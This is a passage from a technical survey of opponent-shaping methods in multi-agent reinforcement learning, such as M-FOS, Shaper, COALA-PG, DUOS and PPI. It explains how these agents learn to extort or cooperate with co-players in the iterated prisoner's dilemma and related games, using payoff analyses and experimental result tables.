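| Advantage Alignment | Its actions | Its advantages, estimated from its rewards | It seeks its own return and chooses actions by their Q-values |
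| Learned incentives | Its parameters, or a model of them | Its gradients, which depend on its rewards | It learns from the payments it receives |
| Reciprocator | Its actions | An estimate of its expected return | It learns from its own return |

The later methods need much less access to the co-player's internals, and LOQA and Advantage Alignment can work from its actions and rewards. But every method in the table needs the co-player's rewards or something calculated from them. This requirement is easy to meet in the Coin Game, because an agent can work out the other's reward from the colour of each coin. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues had to make both sides' valuations public, because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had information that the PPO agents lacked.

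## Can an agent learn to shape others without a formula for how they learn?

LOLA uses a formula to predict its co-player's next learning step. An agent could instead learn by trial and error how its behaviour affects a co-player, if its training covers the whole period in which the co-player learns. Researchers call this arrangement a *meta-game*. A long meta-episode contains many ordinary games, and the co-player updates its policy after each one. The shaping agent tries to maximise its total reward across these games.

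If the co-player always learns by the same rule, its learning is part of how this larger environment works, like the regrowth of apples. An agent can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to find which behaviour brings the most reward in the long run.

The $b, k$ example shows why this favours shaping. Let agent 1 have $b = 0$, so that it earns $(2 - k)q$ per round against a co-player that cooperates at rate $q$. The co-player starts at $q = 0.2$ and adds $0.1(2k - 1)$ to it after each game, staying between 0 and 1. Over 20 games, agent 1 earns:

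| Agent 1's reciprocity | Payoff in the first game | Total over 20 games |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 0$ throughout | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| $k = 1$ throughout | 0.20 | 16.4 |
| $k = 0.8$ throughout | 0.24 | 17.1 |
| $k = 1$ for 15 games, then $k = 0$ | 0.20 | 19.4 |

Never reciprocating earns agent 1 the most in the first game, but it earns by far the least of the four choices over the meta-episode because the co-player soon stops cooperating. Extortion ($k = 0.8$) earns slightly more than full reciprocity. Agent 1 earns the most over the meta-episode by teaching the co-player to cooperate and then exploiting it while it unlearns cooperation.

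### A policy that chooses policies

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to change its policy between games. Their method, M-FOS, has a *meta-policy* that takes both players' latest policies as input and outputs the agent's next policy. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each policy is five probabilities, and a meta-episode has 100 games. They trained the meta-policy with PPO and, separately, with a genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the most successful networks.

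In the Coin Game, the players' policies are neural networks, so the meta-policy instead takes a record of the last game and outputs a short vector that adjusts how the agent plays. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that replacing the policies with this record suits games where past play represents them well enough.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against an independent learner, which averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same kind of learner. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection.

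The learner could have secured −2 by always defecting. It did worse because one gradient step was not enough to reach the best reply before M-FOS changed its policy again. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a co-player that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and calculated a near-best reply to it. M-FOS then learned something close to true extortion and averaged −0.71.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had left open whether LOLA could be exploited by a wider search than gradient methods. M-FOS did this when trained with the genetic algorithm, but when Lu and colleagues trained it with PPO, the two players scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is almost full cooperation. Their main table gives the better of the two M-FOS versions for each pairing.

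When two M-FOS agents train against each other, they are independent learners at the meta level, and the outcome depends on their starting point. Lu and colleagues therefore first trained M-FOS against independent learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The resulting pairs averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44 against a PPO learner, which scored −25, while M-FOS agents scored 21 against each other.

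M-FOS does not use a formula for how its co-player learns, but it has to train with a co-player that does learn and is restarted in every meta-episode. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each training step used 4,096 meta-episodes. In practice, researchers have to simulate the co-player, and the simulation contains the learning rule that the agent is not given. This applies to all the methods in this section.

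### One fixed policy that steers learners

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler method, published at about the same time. Its agent plays one policy for the whole meta-episode, like the agent in the first three rows of the table above. In matrix games, this policy responds only to the previous round. A randomly initialised learner takes 50 learning steps against it. The agent then updates its policy to raise its total reward, and a new learner starts.

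One version of the Good Shepherd calculates the gradient through all 50 of the learner's steps, which requires access to how the learner learns. The other needs only the total reward from each meta-episode. It uses an *evolution strategy*, which adds random noise to the policy's parameters, plays a meta-episode with each noisy copy, and moves the parameters towards the copies that earned the most.

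Balaguer and colleagues tested both on 12 two-player games. In 11 of the games, the trained policy did as well as the best of several alternatives, including tit-for-tat and Pavlov. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did significantly better than all the alternatives.

They also used the gradient version to divide a common fund. Four participants each chose how much of their money to put in, the fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and the agent decided how much each participant received. Under an equal split, participants would get back only 0.4 for each unit they contributed, so they would earn more by keeping their money. The trained agent achieved higher total welfare than an equal split or a split in proportion to contributions, both with simulated learners and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. The agent's objective was the participants' average welfare, so it was not shaping them out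 of self-interest.

Dropouts weaken the human evidence. When a person dropped out, random actions replaced theirs. Balaguer and colleagues removed these actions from the analysis, but the actions made up 39% of the responses, and the remaining players had been playing alongside them.

### One network with a long memory

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two things a shaping agent might remember. *History* is what has happened so far in the current game, which an agent needs in order to reciprocate. *Context* is what happened in earlier games, which an agent can use to tell how the co-player is changing. M-FOS uses separate networks for the two, and the Good Shepherd remembers at most one round.

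Their method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network, whose memory carries over from game to game and resets only at the end of the meta-episode. The network observes only what any player would, and an evolution strategy trains it. These are the rewards to each method and to the independent learner it played against, with only the method's own reward in matching pennies:

| Method | Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Coin Game | IPD in the Matrix |
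|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9 | 4.6, −3.4 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8 | 3.1, 2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0 | 5.4, −4.2 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| Independent learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6, 5.6 |

A fixed policy can't win at matching pennies, because the learner can always guarantee an average payoff of zero by choosing at random. An agent with memory can respond to how the learner is currently playing and keep changing its own play.

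*IPD in the Matrix* is a grid world in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each player's probability of cooperating is the share of its coins that are cooperate coins. Shaper and its co-player each earned about four times as much as two independent learners. Shaper achieved this by collecting most of the coins early in the meta-episode, especially the defect coins. This left the co-player with cooperate coins, which earned it some reward, and it learned to collect them. The M-FOS figures for the two grid worlds come from a version trained by evolution. When trained with PPO, M-FOS earned only 7.4 in this game.

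Khan and colleagues tested whether remembering earlier games helps Shaper by having its co-player stop learning after two games of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Shaper switched to exploiting the co-player's fixed policy and averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 when they erased its memory between games. In matching pennies, erasing the memory removed Shaper's advantage when games lasted two rounds but made no difference when they lasted 100, because Shaper could then work out the co-player's habits within a single game.

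All these shapers had trained only against independent learners. When Khan and colleagues paired them with each other in IPD in the Matrix, two Shapers earned 16.5 each, but Shaper and M-FOS earned only 7.3 and 5.1 when they played each other, and two Good Shepherds earned nothing.

### What is wrong with the Coin Game?

In the Coin Game, the Good Shepherd did at least as well as Shaper, although it has no memory of its own and reciprocity should require memory. Khan and colleagues found that an agent can often tell from the board what a player has just done. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players almost certainly both went for the same coin, so one of them was taking the other's colour. This arrangement could otherwise occur only at the start of a game, with a probability of 0.12%. An agent can therefore retaliate by reacting to the current board.

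Their other objection is that, late in training, a shaper that knows the game well meets co-players that have just started to learn. It can collect every coin before they reach one, so they never learn anything. Its high score then comes from beating beginners rather than from shaping how they learn. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that a new co-player can learn against an experienced independent learner. In their experiments, showing each player the board from its own position helped.

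Much of the evidence for opponent shaping outside matrix games comes from versions of the Coin Game. Earlier agents may have reciprocated, but a good score there is weak evidence that an agent remembers and responds to its co-player's conduct over time.

### Credit across a batch of games

Evolution strategies need many meta-episodes because they use only the total reward from each. A policy gradient can also use the timing of rewards, but Meulemans and colleagues found that the obvious way to calculate the gradient is wrong when the co-player learns from batches.

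Reinforcement learners usually play many copies of a game in parallel and update on all of them together. Suppose there are $B$ copies. An action by the shaping agent in one copy affects the rest of the current game in that copy only. It also slightly changes the co-player's next update, which affects the later games in *every* copy. The COALA-PG gradient (for "co-agent learning-aware policy gradients") accounts for both effects:

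$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t^b \mid h_t^b)\left(\frac{1}{B}\,G_t^b + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B} F_t^{b'}\right)\right]$$

Here $a_t^b$ is the agent's action in copy $b$, and $h_t^b$ is everything it has observed in that copy, including earlier games. $G_t^b$ is the reward still to come in the current game, and $F_t^{b'}$ is the reward from all later games in copy $b'$.

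Suppose an act of reciprocity lowers the agent's reward by 1 now but, by affecting the co-player's learning, raises the agent's later reward by 2 in total, spread evenly over 16 copies. Averaged over the copies, the action is worth $(-1 + 2)/16$, so the agent should do more of it. COALA-PG gives the action exactly this credit. A method that counts only rewards from the copy in which the action took place would include the loss of 1 but only $2/16$ of later gain, and would discourage the action.

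The gradient sums these credits over the copies instead of averaging them. One action has only about $1/B$ of the influence on the co-player's update, so averaging the credits too would make the incentive to shape disappear in large batches. With summed credits, one such action in every copy has a combined value of 1, whatever the batch size.

According to Meulemans and colleagues' analysis, M-FOS also averages later rewards over the batch but omits the factor $1/B$ in front of $G_t^b$. In the example, it would credit the action with $-1 + 2/16 = -0.875$. This gives the current game 16 times too much weight, and the error grows with the batch size.

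Meulemans and colleagues trained the same recurrent network with each gradient. Against independent learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the COALA-PG agents began by defecting little, which taught the learners to cooperate, and exploited them towards the end of the meta-episode. Agents trained with the M-FOS gradient defected from the start and earned less. When training mixed independent learners with other shapers, COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other, while M-FOS agents ended in mutual defection. (Without independent learners in the mixture, COALA-PG agents defected too.)

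This is consistent with the cooperation that Lu and colleagues found, since they calculated returns exactly instead of estimating them from a batch. But it suggests that M-FOS's success in small games depended on those exact returns.

The researchers also built a two-player version of Cleanup on a five-by-four grid, with apples in one column and dirt in another. Apples stop growing once three patches of dirt build up. Each player has a beam that can freeze the other for five steps. COALA-PG agents taught independent learners to use the beam less and do more than their share of the cleaning. The learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods. Pairs of COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly, rarely used the beam, and earned more than pairs trained with the M-FOS gradient.

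### A discovered update rule

Shaper and COALA-PG agents adapt to a co-player through a network's memory, which makes their learning rule hard to identify. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, a method that trains a separate network to act as the update rule. This network then trains a second network to play the game, starting from a random policy in every meta-episode.

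A match in the matrix games lasts 20 rounds. For each possible outcome of the previous round, the rule takes four quantities from the match:

- how often that outcome occurred;
- how often the co-player cooperated after it;
- the agent's own probability of cooperating after it;
- the agent's average reward in those rounds.

The rule also takes the agent's own payoff table, and it outputs how much to raise or lower each probability of cooperating. It never receives the co-player's policy, rewards or learning method. However, each rule trains on a single game, so training can still build the co-player's incentives into the rule.

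During training, 40% of meta-episodes are against a copy of the rule, 40% against an independent learner, 10% against a player that almost always cooperates and 10% against one that almost always defects. Each meta-episode has 100 matches, with extra weight on the early ones so that the rule works quickly. Lee and colleagues avoid having to differentiate through anyone's learning by adding noise to the rule's outputs and reinforcing the changes that led to higher rewards than in other meta-episodes with the same starting policies.

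They then make the rule harder to exploit. In each of six rounds, they freeze the rule and train an *exploiter* that sees the agent's current policy before choosing its own. They add the exploiters to the training mixture, which also includes fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and Pavlov. The exploiters account for 30% of meta-episodes. In matching pennies, this reduced a newly trained exploiter's potential gain from 0.376 to 0.144. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the gain fell from 0.106 to 0.078, which could be due to chance, and the tournament score barely changed.

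With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round against an independent learner, which averaged 0.90. By the end, the learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the learner cooperated only 14% of the time. So the learner cooperated because of how DUOS's policy changed from match to match, which is good evidence of shaping.

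### The tournament

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in tournaments in five games. Four methods played all of them. The scores run from 0 for the worst entrant in a game to 1 for the best, and leave out matches between copies:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
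| Shaper | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Independent learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUOS had the best average but came first only in the prisoner's dilemma. It came first there because its own rewards were high on average, even though it earned less than its co-player in six of eight pairings. It earned 1.73 per round against M-FOS and 1.93 against Shaper, far below the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation.

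The comparison partly reflects what each method trained on. The M-FOS and Shaper entrants had trained only against independent learners, while DUOS had also trained against copies of itself, fixed strategies and exploiters. Lee and colleagues left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they could not reproduce the published results. They rebuilt COALA-PG, which has no released code, and matched its results against independent learners, but could not reproduce the cooperation that came from mixed training. Their version, trained only to exploit learners, finished last in the prisoner's dilemma. The reconstruction may be at fault, but COALA-PG's cooperation result still hasn't been independently confirmed.

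In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, with no further training. It came third of seven in Chicken, where both players get nothing if neither swerves. M-FOS and Shaper almost never swerved, and DUOS didn't either, so it earned about 0.1 per round against each. A rule trained on Chicken swerved against M-FOS and earned 0.98. In a tournament without Shaper, this rule raised DUOS's average from 1.81 to 2.11 but dropped it from first to third, because swerving helped its rivals even more.

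In Stag Hunt, the transferred rule came fifth of seven but earned more than its co-player in every pairing. A player can earn more than its co-player only by hunting hare while the other hunts stag, which gives up the larger reward for hunting stag together. The transferred rule played both games respectably, though training on each game raised its average score.

The Coin Game required a different kind of rule, which can only keep an ordinary policy-gradient step at full size, shrink it or reverse it, depending on which coins the players last took. After training, the rule left the step almost unchanged in every case. DUOS was therefore an ordinary independent learner in this game, so its third place is not evidence of shaping.

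### Did the shaping come from self-interest?

When two DUOS agents played the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperated in 93% of rounds, and in nearly all rounds by the end. Agents whose rules came from separate training runs behaved similarly. Lee and colleagues describe the objective as the agent's own return over its lifetime. If so, these self-interested agents learned both to exploit learners and to cooperate with each other.

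But in self-play training, each copy receives credit for the *mean* of the two players' values,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(V^1 + V^2).$$

Apart from scaling, this is the social reward with $w = 1$, where an agent values its co-player's payoff as much as its own. If the other copy cooperates, switching from defection to cooperation lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the copy's by 3, so the credited value rises by 0.5. If the other copy defects, the agent's payoff falls by 1 and the copy's rises by 4, so the credited value rises by 1.5. Cooperation is the better move in both cases, even without shaping.

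Lee and colleagues defend this choice for a variant trained only in self-play, though they also call its objective one of common interest. They argue that when one rule controls both players in a symmetric game, each expects the same return, so the mean equals what either can expect for itself. This holds if every change to the rule applies to both players. It does not cover an agent that could change its own rule while the other's stayed the same, and in a social dilemma such an agent has a reason to defect. The shared Q-table of Bertrand and colleagues hid the temptation to defect in much the same way.

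DUOS's exploitation of independent learners therefore emerged from self-interest, without anyone specifying it, because DUOS received credit only for its own value when playing them. Its cooperation with copies of itself came from training that rewarded each copy for the other's success. The rule also learned to tell from play alone whether to exploit a co-player or cooperate with it, since nothing in its input identifies the co-player.

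M-FOS is better evidence that self-interested shapers can learn to cooperate. In its self-play training, two separately initialised agents each learn from their own reward, and Lee and colleagues' reproduction scored 2.99 out of a possible 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. However, those agents could read each other's policies and had first trained against independent learners. The direct test for DUOS would be to repeat the training with each copy credited only for its own value, but Lee and colleagues do not report this experiment.

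## Why does shaping sometimes end in cooperation and sometimes in exploitation?

Shapers that train only against independent learners learn to exploit them. Pairs of M-FOS or COALA-PG agents can learn to cooperate, but only when their training also included independent learners. Meulemans and colleagues explain both outcomes with an analysis of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They argue that agents first learn to reciprocate because this lets them extort an independent learner, and that two agents that have learned this then do better by giving in to each other's extortion and cooperating.

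Their agents use memory-one policies, so the researchers can calculate returns and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from play.

### Extorting a learner

Meulemans and colleagues first trained a learning-aware agent against independent learners to maximize its own total payoff over the course of their training. The agent learned to extort them, even when it started out always defecting.

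Press and Dyson's extortion strategies fix a ratio $\chi$ between what the extortioner earns and what its co-player earns. With the usual payoff table, one such strategy for each ratio has $b = 0$ and

$$k = \frac{\chi + 2}{2\chi + 1}.$$

At $\chi = 1$ this is tit-for-tat, and at $\chi = 2$ it is the extortioner with $k = 0.8$ from the first section. As $\chi$ grows, $k$ falls towards one half, where even a very patient co-player stops gaining from cooperation. The learner's gradient is $2k - 1$, so learning is also slower against a greedier extortioner.

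The researchers found that Press and Dyson's full family of strategies closely fit 64 learned policies but not 64 random ones. They did not expect a perfect fit, because their agents also earn rewards while the learner is still changing.

### When two extortioners meet

Two extortioners with $b = 0$ and $k = 0.8$ end up defecting against each other and earn zero. But when Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other, the agents became cooperative.

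The gradient for two reciprocating players, given in the section on independent learners, shows why. When both have $k = 0.8$, player 1's payoff rises with its generosity $b$ at a rate of about 1.7. Each player gains by becoming more generous because the other returns most of the extra cooperation. If both raise $b$ to 0.1, they cooperate half the time. At $b = 0.2$, they always cooperate and earn 1 each.

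This stage involves no shaping. The agents' policies stay fixed within a meta-episode, so Meulemans and colleagues train them against each other with the same gradient an independent learner would use. Independent learners that started with $k = 0.8$ would also cooperate. Extortion produces this high $k$, which a freshly initialised policy lacks.

Extortion also isn't sufficient for cooperation. Two extortioners that never changed their policies would keep earning zero, so at least one has to respond to the incentive the other provides.

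### Why mixed groups cooperate

In a mixed group, a learning-aware agent plays some games against independent learners and others against learning-aware agents. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the two. In the $b, k$ example, the co-players push agent 1's parameters in these directions:

| Co-player | Push on reciprocity, $k$ | Push on generosity, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | Up from low values, since reciprocity teaches it to cooperate | −1, since generosity teaches it nothing |
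| Learning-aware agent with $k$ near 0 | Down, or none if it always defects | −1 |
| Learning-aware agent with $k = 0.8$, the same as agent 1 | None at first, then up once it cooperates | +1.7 |

In a group of only learning-aware agents, every agent starts with a low $k$, and the gradients lead to defection. The agents have a long enough horizon to benefit from teaching, but their co-players don't change during a meta-episode, so they never discover that they can teach cooperation by reciprocating. Meulemans and colleagues found that such groups could not escape mutual defection, while mixed groups learned to cooperate.

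Mutual defection between learning-aware agents is no longer a Nash equilibrium when they also play against independent learners. Suppose every learning-aware agent always defects, and one of them begins to return cooperation. It loses nothing against the other defectors, which never cooperate, and it gains against the learners. In the numerical check by Meulemans and colleagues, the only parameter with a non-zero gradient at mutual defection was the probability of cooperating after the agent had defected and its co-player had cooperated.

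In another experiment, mixed groups started close to pure defection, with a 1% chance of cooperating. The learning-aware agents quickly learned to shape the independent learners, but took longer to cooperate with each other. Shaping an independent learner doesn't require a cooperative opening move, so only the games between learning-aware agents pushed them to open cooperatively.

Once $k$ is high, generosity lowers Agent 1's payoff by 1 against an independent learner but raises it against another extortioner, by 1.7 if that extortioner has $k = 0.8$. Agent 1 therefore becomes more generous as long as independent learners make up less than about 62% of its co-players, or about 81% if every $k$ is 0.9. With more learners than this, extortion would remain the better policy. In the experiments with neural networks, learners made up 75% of co-players.

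Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in these groups either, because an agent can shape learners faster by departing from it slightly. The policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with each other.

This account explains why Lu and colleagues succeeded when they trained M-FOS against independent learners before gradually introducing other M-FOS agents. Lee and colleagues also trained DUOS against a mixture of opponents, but in self-play they credited each copy with the average of both copies' values, so we can't tell from their results whether selfish agents would cooperate.

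### Why more foresight makes LOLA worse

LOLA agents learn to cooperate with each other although their group contains no independent learners. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the independent learner that each LOLA agent simulates. The agent starts from its co-player's current policy, simulates one or more steps of independent learning, and updates its own policy to do well against the result. After only a few steps, the simulated learner still resembles the real co-player, so the LOLA agent learns to shape a learner and to play against another extortioner at the same time, as it would in a mixed group.

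If this is right, simulating more steps should make LOLA less cooperative, because the simulated learner becomes less like the real co-player. Meulemans and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents that simulated between 1 and 20 steps. Pairs that simulated a few steps cooperated, but those that simulated many earned low rewards.

The low rewards arose because two LOLA agents with this much foresight each tried to extort the other and neither yielded, not because they defected unconditionally. When the researchers fixed a policy that had emerged from 20-step training and trained a new independent learner against it, the policy extorted the learner into unequal cooperation.

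In the $b, k$ example, an independent learner that faces $k = 0.8$ learns to cooperate more after both cooperation and defection. After enough simulated steps, it cooperates almost unconditionally, and its own $k$ is close to zero. Generosity towards this simulated learner lowers the LOLA agent's payoff by 1 and brings almost nothing back, so the LOLA agent stays ungenerous, even though its real co-player still has a high $k$ and would have returned most of the extra cooperation.

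Meulemans and colleagues then added the ordinary gradient against the co-player's real policy, which improved the results of agents that looked many steps ahead. They gave this gradient no weight when agents looked one or two steps ahead, and 60% of the weight when they looked 20 steps ahead. The improvement is good evidence for their explanation, because the added gradient restores only the incentive that the longer simulation had removed.

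Too little foresight also prevents cooperation, as Willi and colleagues found when the simulated step was very small.

### Learning during the game

All these shapers train with a co-player that updates its weights between games, or with a simulation of one. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues proposed that a co-player adapting *within* a game could replace these. Such a co-player uses in-context learning, which means it changes its behaviour in response to what it has observed while its weights stay the same.

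Their agents are recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, and they see the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy whose five probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent which kind of co-player it faces, so it has to infer this from play. It is trained only on its own reward.

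Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first is A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that treats co-players as part of the environment. The second, *predictive policy improvement* (PPI), trains a network to predict observations, rewards and the agent's own actions. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the return $\hat Q$ from each action. It then chooses actions with probability

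$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,\hat Q(x, a)\big),$$

where $x$ is the history and $p$ is the network's prediction of what the agent would do. With $\beta = 0.01$, an action that returns 10 more than another has its odds raised by about 10%. The network then trains on the resulting games, so the improved behaviour becomes part of its next prediction, and the cycle repeats for 30 phases.

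With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, although the random strategies gave them little direct reason to. Over a long game, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of strategies drawn this way. The random strategies instead reward agents for quickly working out how a co-player responds.

### The four steps

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages, mainly with PPI agents.

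1. They trained agents only against random fixed strategies. Within a single episode, these agents worked out how a co-player behaved and settled on a best response.
2. They froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which responded by cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They trained two of the resulting extortioners against each other. Each led the other to cooperate more within an episode, and weight updates then made both more cooperative from the start.
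4. They trained agents on the full mixture. Early in this training, learning agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and became more cooperative later in it. Against most fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat, they defected.

An agent that is good at finding best responses can be extorted, because cooperating is the best response to any strategy that reciprocates enough, even one that takes the larger share. Always defecting would protect an agent from extortion, but it would also prevent others from teaching it to cooperate.

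The A2C results are less clear. A2C's extortioner earned about 1.25 per round against the frozen agent, while PPI's earned about 0.9, less than the 1 per round from mutual cooperation. But the A2C extortioner behaved irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suspect a complex adversarial strategy instead of simple extortion. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they first became cooperative, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting.

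The paper attributes this to unstable training. A lack of practice may also have contributed, since agents that always cooperate rarely have to respond to defection, and LOQA's policies deteriorated in the same situation. In the full mixture, the fixed strategies keep giving agents practice at responding to defection, and A2C agents did learn to cooperate there.

The early-training results are the best evidence that the same process operates in the full mixture. The third step shows only what happens between two agents that have already learned to extort, whereas agents in the mixture learn to infer, extort and cooperate at the same time.

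### What happens when agents know whom they face

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the training set-up. In one ablation, they told each agent at the start of the episode who its co-player was. The agent received the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros if its co-player was another learning agent. These agents learned to defect against each other.

According to the extortion account, this happens because an agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate policy for that case. It no longer has to work out how the co-player responds, so it doesn't become extortable. What agents learn against fixed strategies then doesn't affect how they play against other learners, much as in a group made up only of learning-aware agents.

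Another possible explanation is that the extra input made the task harder to learn. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) gives this reason for a similar result in a different setting, where agents also chose their partners and identity information hindered cooperation. Comparing how identified and unidentified agents adapt within an episode would help separate the two explanations, because only the extortion account predicts that identified agents stop adapting to other learners.

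That paper also found that cooperation spread fastest when agents saw only a co-player's last action. Exploitation was then risky, because would-be defectors couldn't tell an unconditional cooperator from a player that would retaliate. Uncertainty about a co-player's strategy can therefore favour cooperation even without extortion.

In the other ablation by Weis and colleagues, learning agents trained only against one another and again ended in mutual defection. For A2C, this isolates the effect of removing the fixed strategies. For PPI, the pretraining also changed. PPI's network is normally pretrained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, but in this ablation it was pretrained on purely random moves. A random player never responds to its co-player, so a network trained on such games should predict that cooperation brings nothing in return. PPI agents may have defected for this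 reason, and not because they lacked varied co-players during the main training.

Neither ablation establishes which feature of the fixed strategies matters. Weis and colleagues stress the strategies' diversity, but a few also reward cooperation directly. Removing the strongly reciprocal strategies and keeping the rest would test whether diversity is enough.

### Is explicit learning-awareness unnecessary?

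Weis and colleagues conclude that agents can learn to cooperate without the complex techniques of earlier methods, and their results support this for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The agents have no formula for how a co-player learns, and training needs neither meta-episodes nor a division into shapers and independent learners. The A2C agents are themselves independent learners. With a one-round memory, they have no robust way to cooperate under this payoff table, so the longer memory and varied co-players make a large difference.

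The agents still have to infer how their co-player behaves. PPI trains a network to predict the co-player's moves, while A2C agents have to form any such model in their memory. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that best responses to accurate predictions can leave two agents defecting. Here, though, weight updates improve a policy over whole episodes against a co-player that is also drawing inferences. If reciprocating early leads the co-player to cooperate later, ordinary reinforcement learning can learn this, just as it can learn that apples grow back.

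The designers still make assumptions about co-players, but they do so by choosing training partners instead of specifying a learning rule. They chose memory-one strategies, drew them uniformly and used them in half of all episodes. It is still unknown how much any of these choices can change before cooperation fails.

Weis and colleagues call their approach scalable, but their experiments cover only one two-player matrix game. In a larger group, an agent that withdraws cooperation usually hurts everyone, so the others may find it harder to tell what it is responding to. In a sequential social dilemma, an agent would also have to recognise cooperation in a long series of movements.

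Larger networks might also learn to exploit the fixed episode length, which the small ones apparently don't do. They would first learn to defect at the end of an episode, and then earlier and earlier.

### Agents that predict themselves

PPI is a practical approximation to the theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from the same team at Google. The paper points out that learning-aware methods often implicitly assume that co-players are not learning-aware. If co-players are learning-aware too, each agent has to predict a co-player that is predicting it in return, which leads to an infinite regress.

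Their solution is an idealised Bayesian agent that treats itself as part of the world it tries to predict. It forms beliefs about its own future actions along with everything else, and gives simpler possible worlds a higher prior probability. Worlds with similar agents are simpler to describe, so the agent tends to expect others to behave as it does.

Agents can cooperate without extortion or even repeated play if each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Under standard game theory, each should defect because its choice has no effect on the other's. But an agent that follows *evidential decision theory* will cooperate, because its own cooperation is evidence that its copy has probably cooperated too. Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners were in a similar position because they shared one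 table and always made the same move.

PPI agents might cooperate partly for this reason. Their networks train on games from all earlier phases. If both agents became more cooperative over time, games in which an agent cooperated would tend to come from later phases, when its co-player was also more likely to cooperate. The network could then predict that the co-player will cooperate whenever the agent itself does. A2C agents do not simulate the consequences of their actions, so their cooperation is better evidence for the extortion account.

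The theory does not settle whether agents will cooperate. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that their ideal agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if the true world is among the possibilities they consider. In this equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. Weis and colleagues prove that PPI agents also reach one if their training converges and their predictions become perfect.

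But the agents can be wrong about the consequences of actions they never take. Two agents that always defect are in such an equilibrium if each believes that cooperating would go badly. Two agents that always cooperate are also in one if each wrongly expects endless punishment for defecting. The training process has to determine which of these equilibria the agents reach, and the extortion account is an attempt to explain how.

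### Variation without shaping

Meulemans and colleagues describe short-sighted learners as essential for full cooperation among their learning-aware agents. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that mixed populations can also reach cooperation without any learning-aware agents. They simulated 2,500 independent learners that all played one another and followed the exact gradient of their own payoff. Each learner used a $b, k$ strategy, and cooperation gave the co-player twice the payoff that the cooperator gave up.

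When all the agents learned at the same speed, the population ended in unconditional defection. When learning rates varied around the same average, it settled at about $b = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$. Agents with this strategy always return cooperation and forgive about half of all defections, which is as generous as they can be without making defection profitable.

In both cases, the agents first lost nearly all their generosity. The outcome then depended on how many of them still reciprocated strongly. With varied learning rates, the slow learners had changed little by then, so they kept a high $k$ for the others to respond to. A few strong reciprocators can be enough, because two of them sustain cooperation for a long time once one starts it. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, when generosity is almost gone, an agent with $k = 0.95$ gains by reciprocating more strongly if just over half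 a percent of its co-players have the same $k$ and the rest defect.

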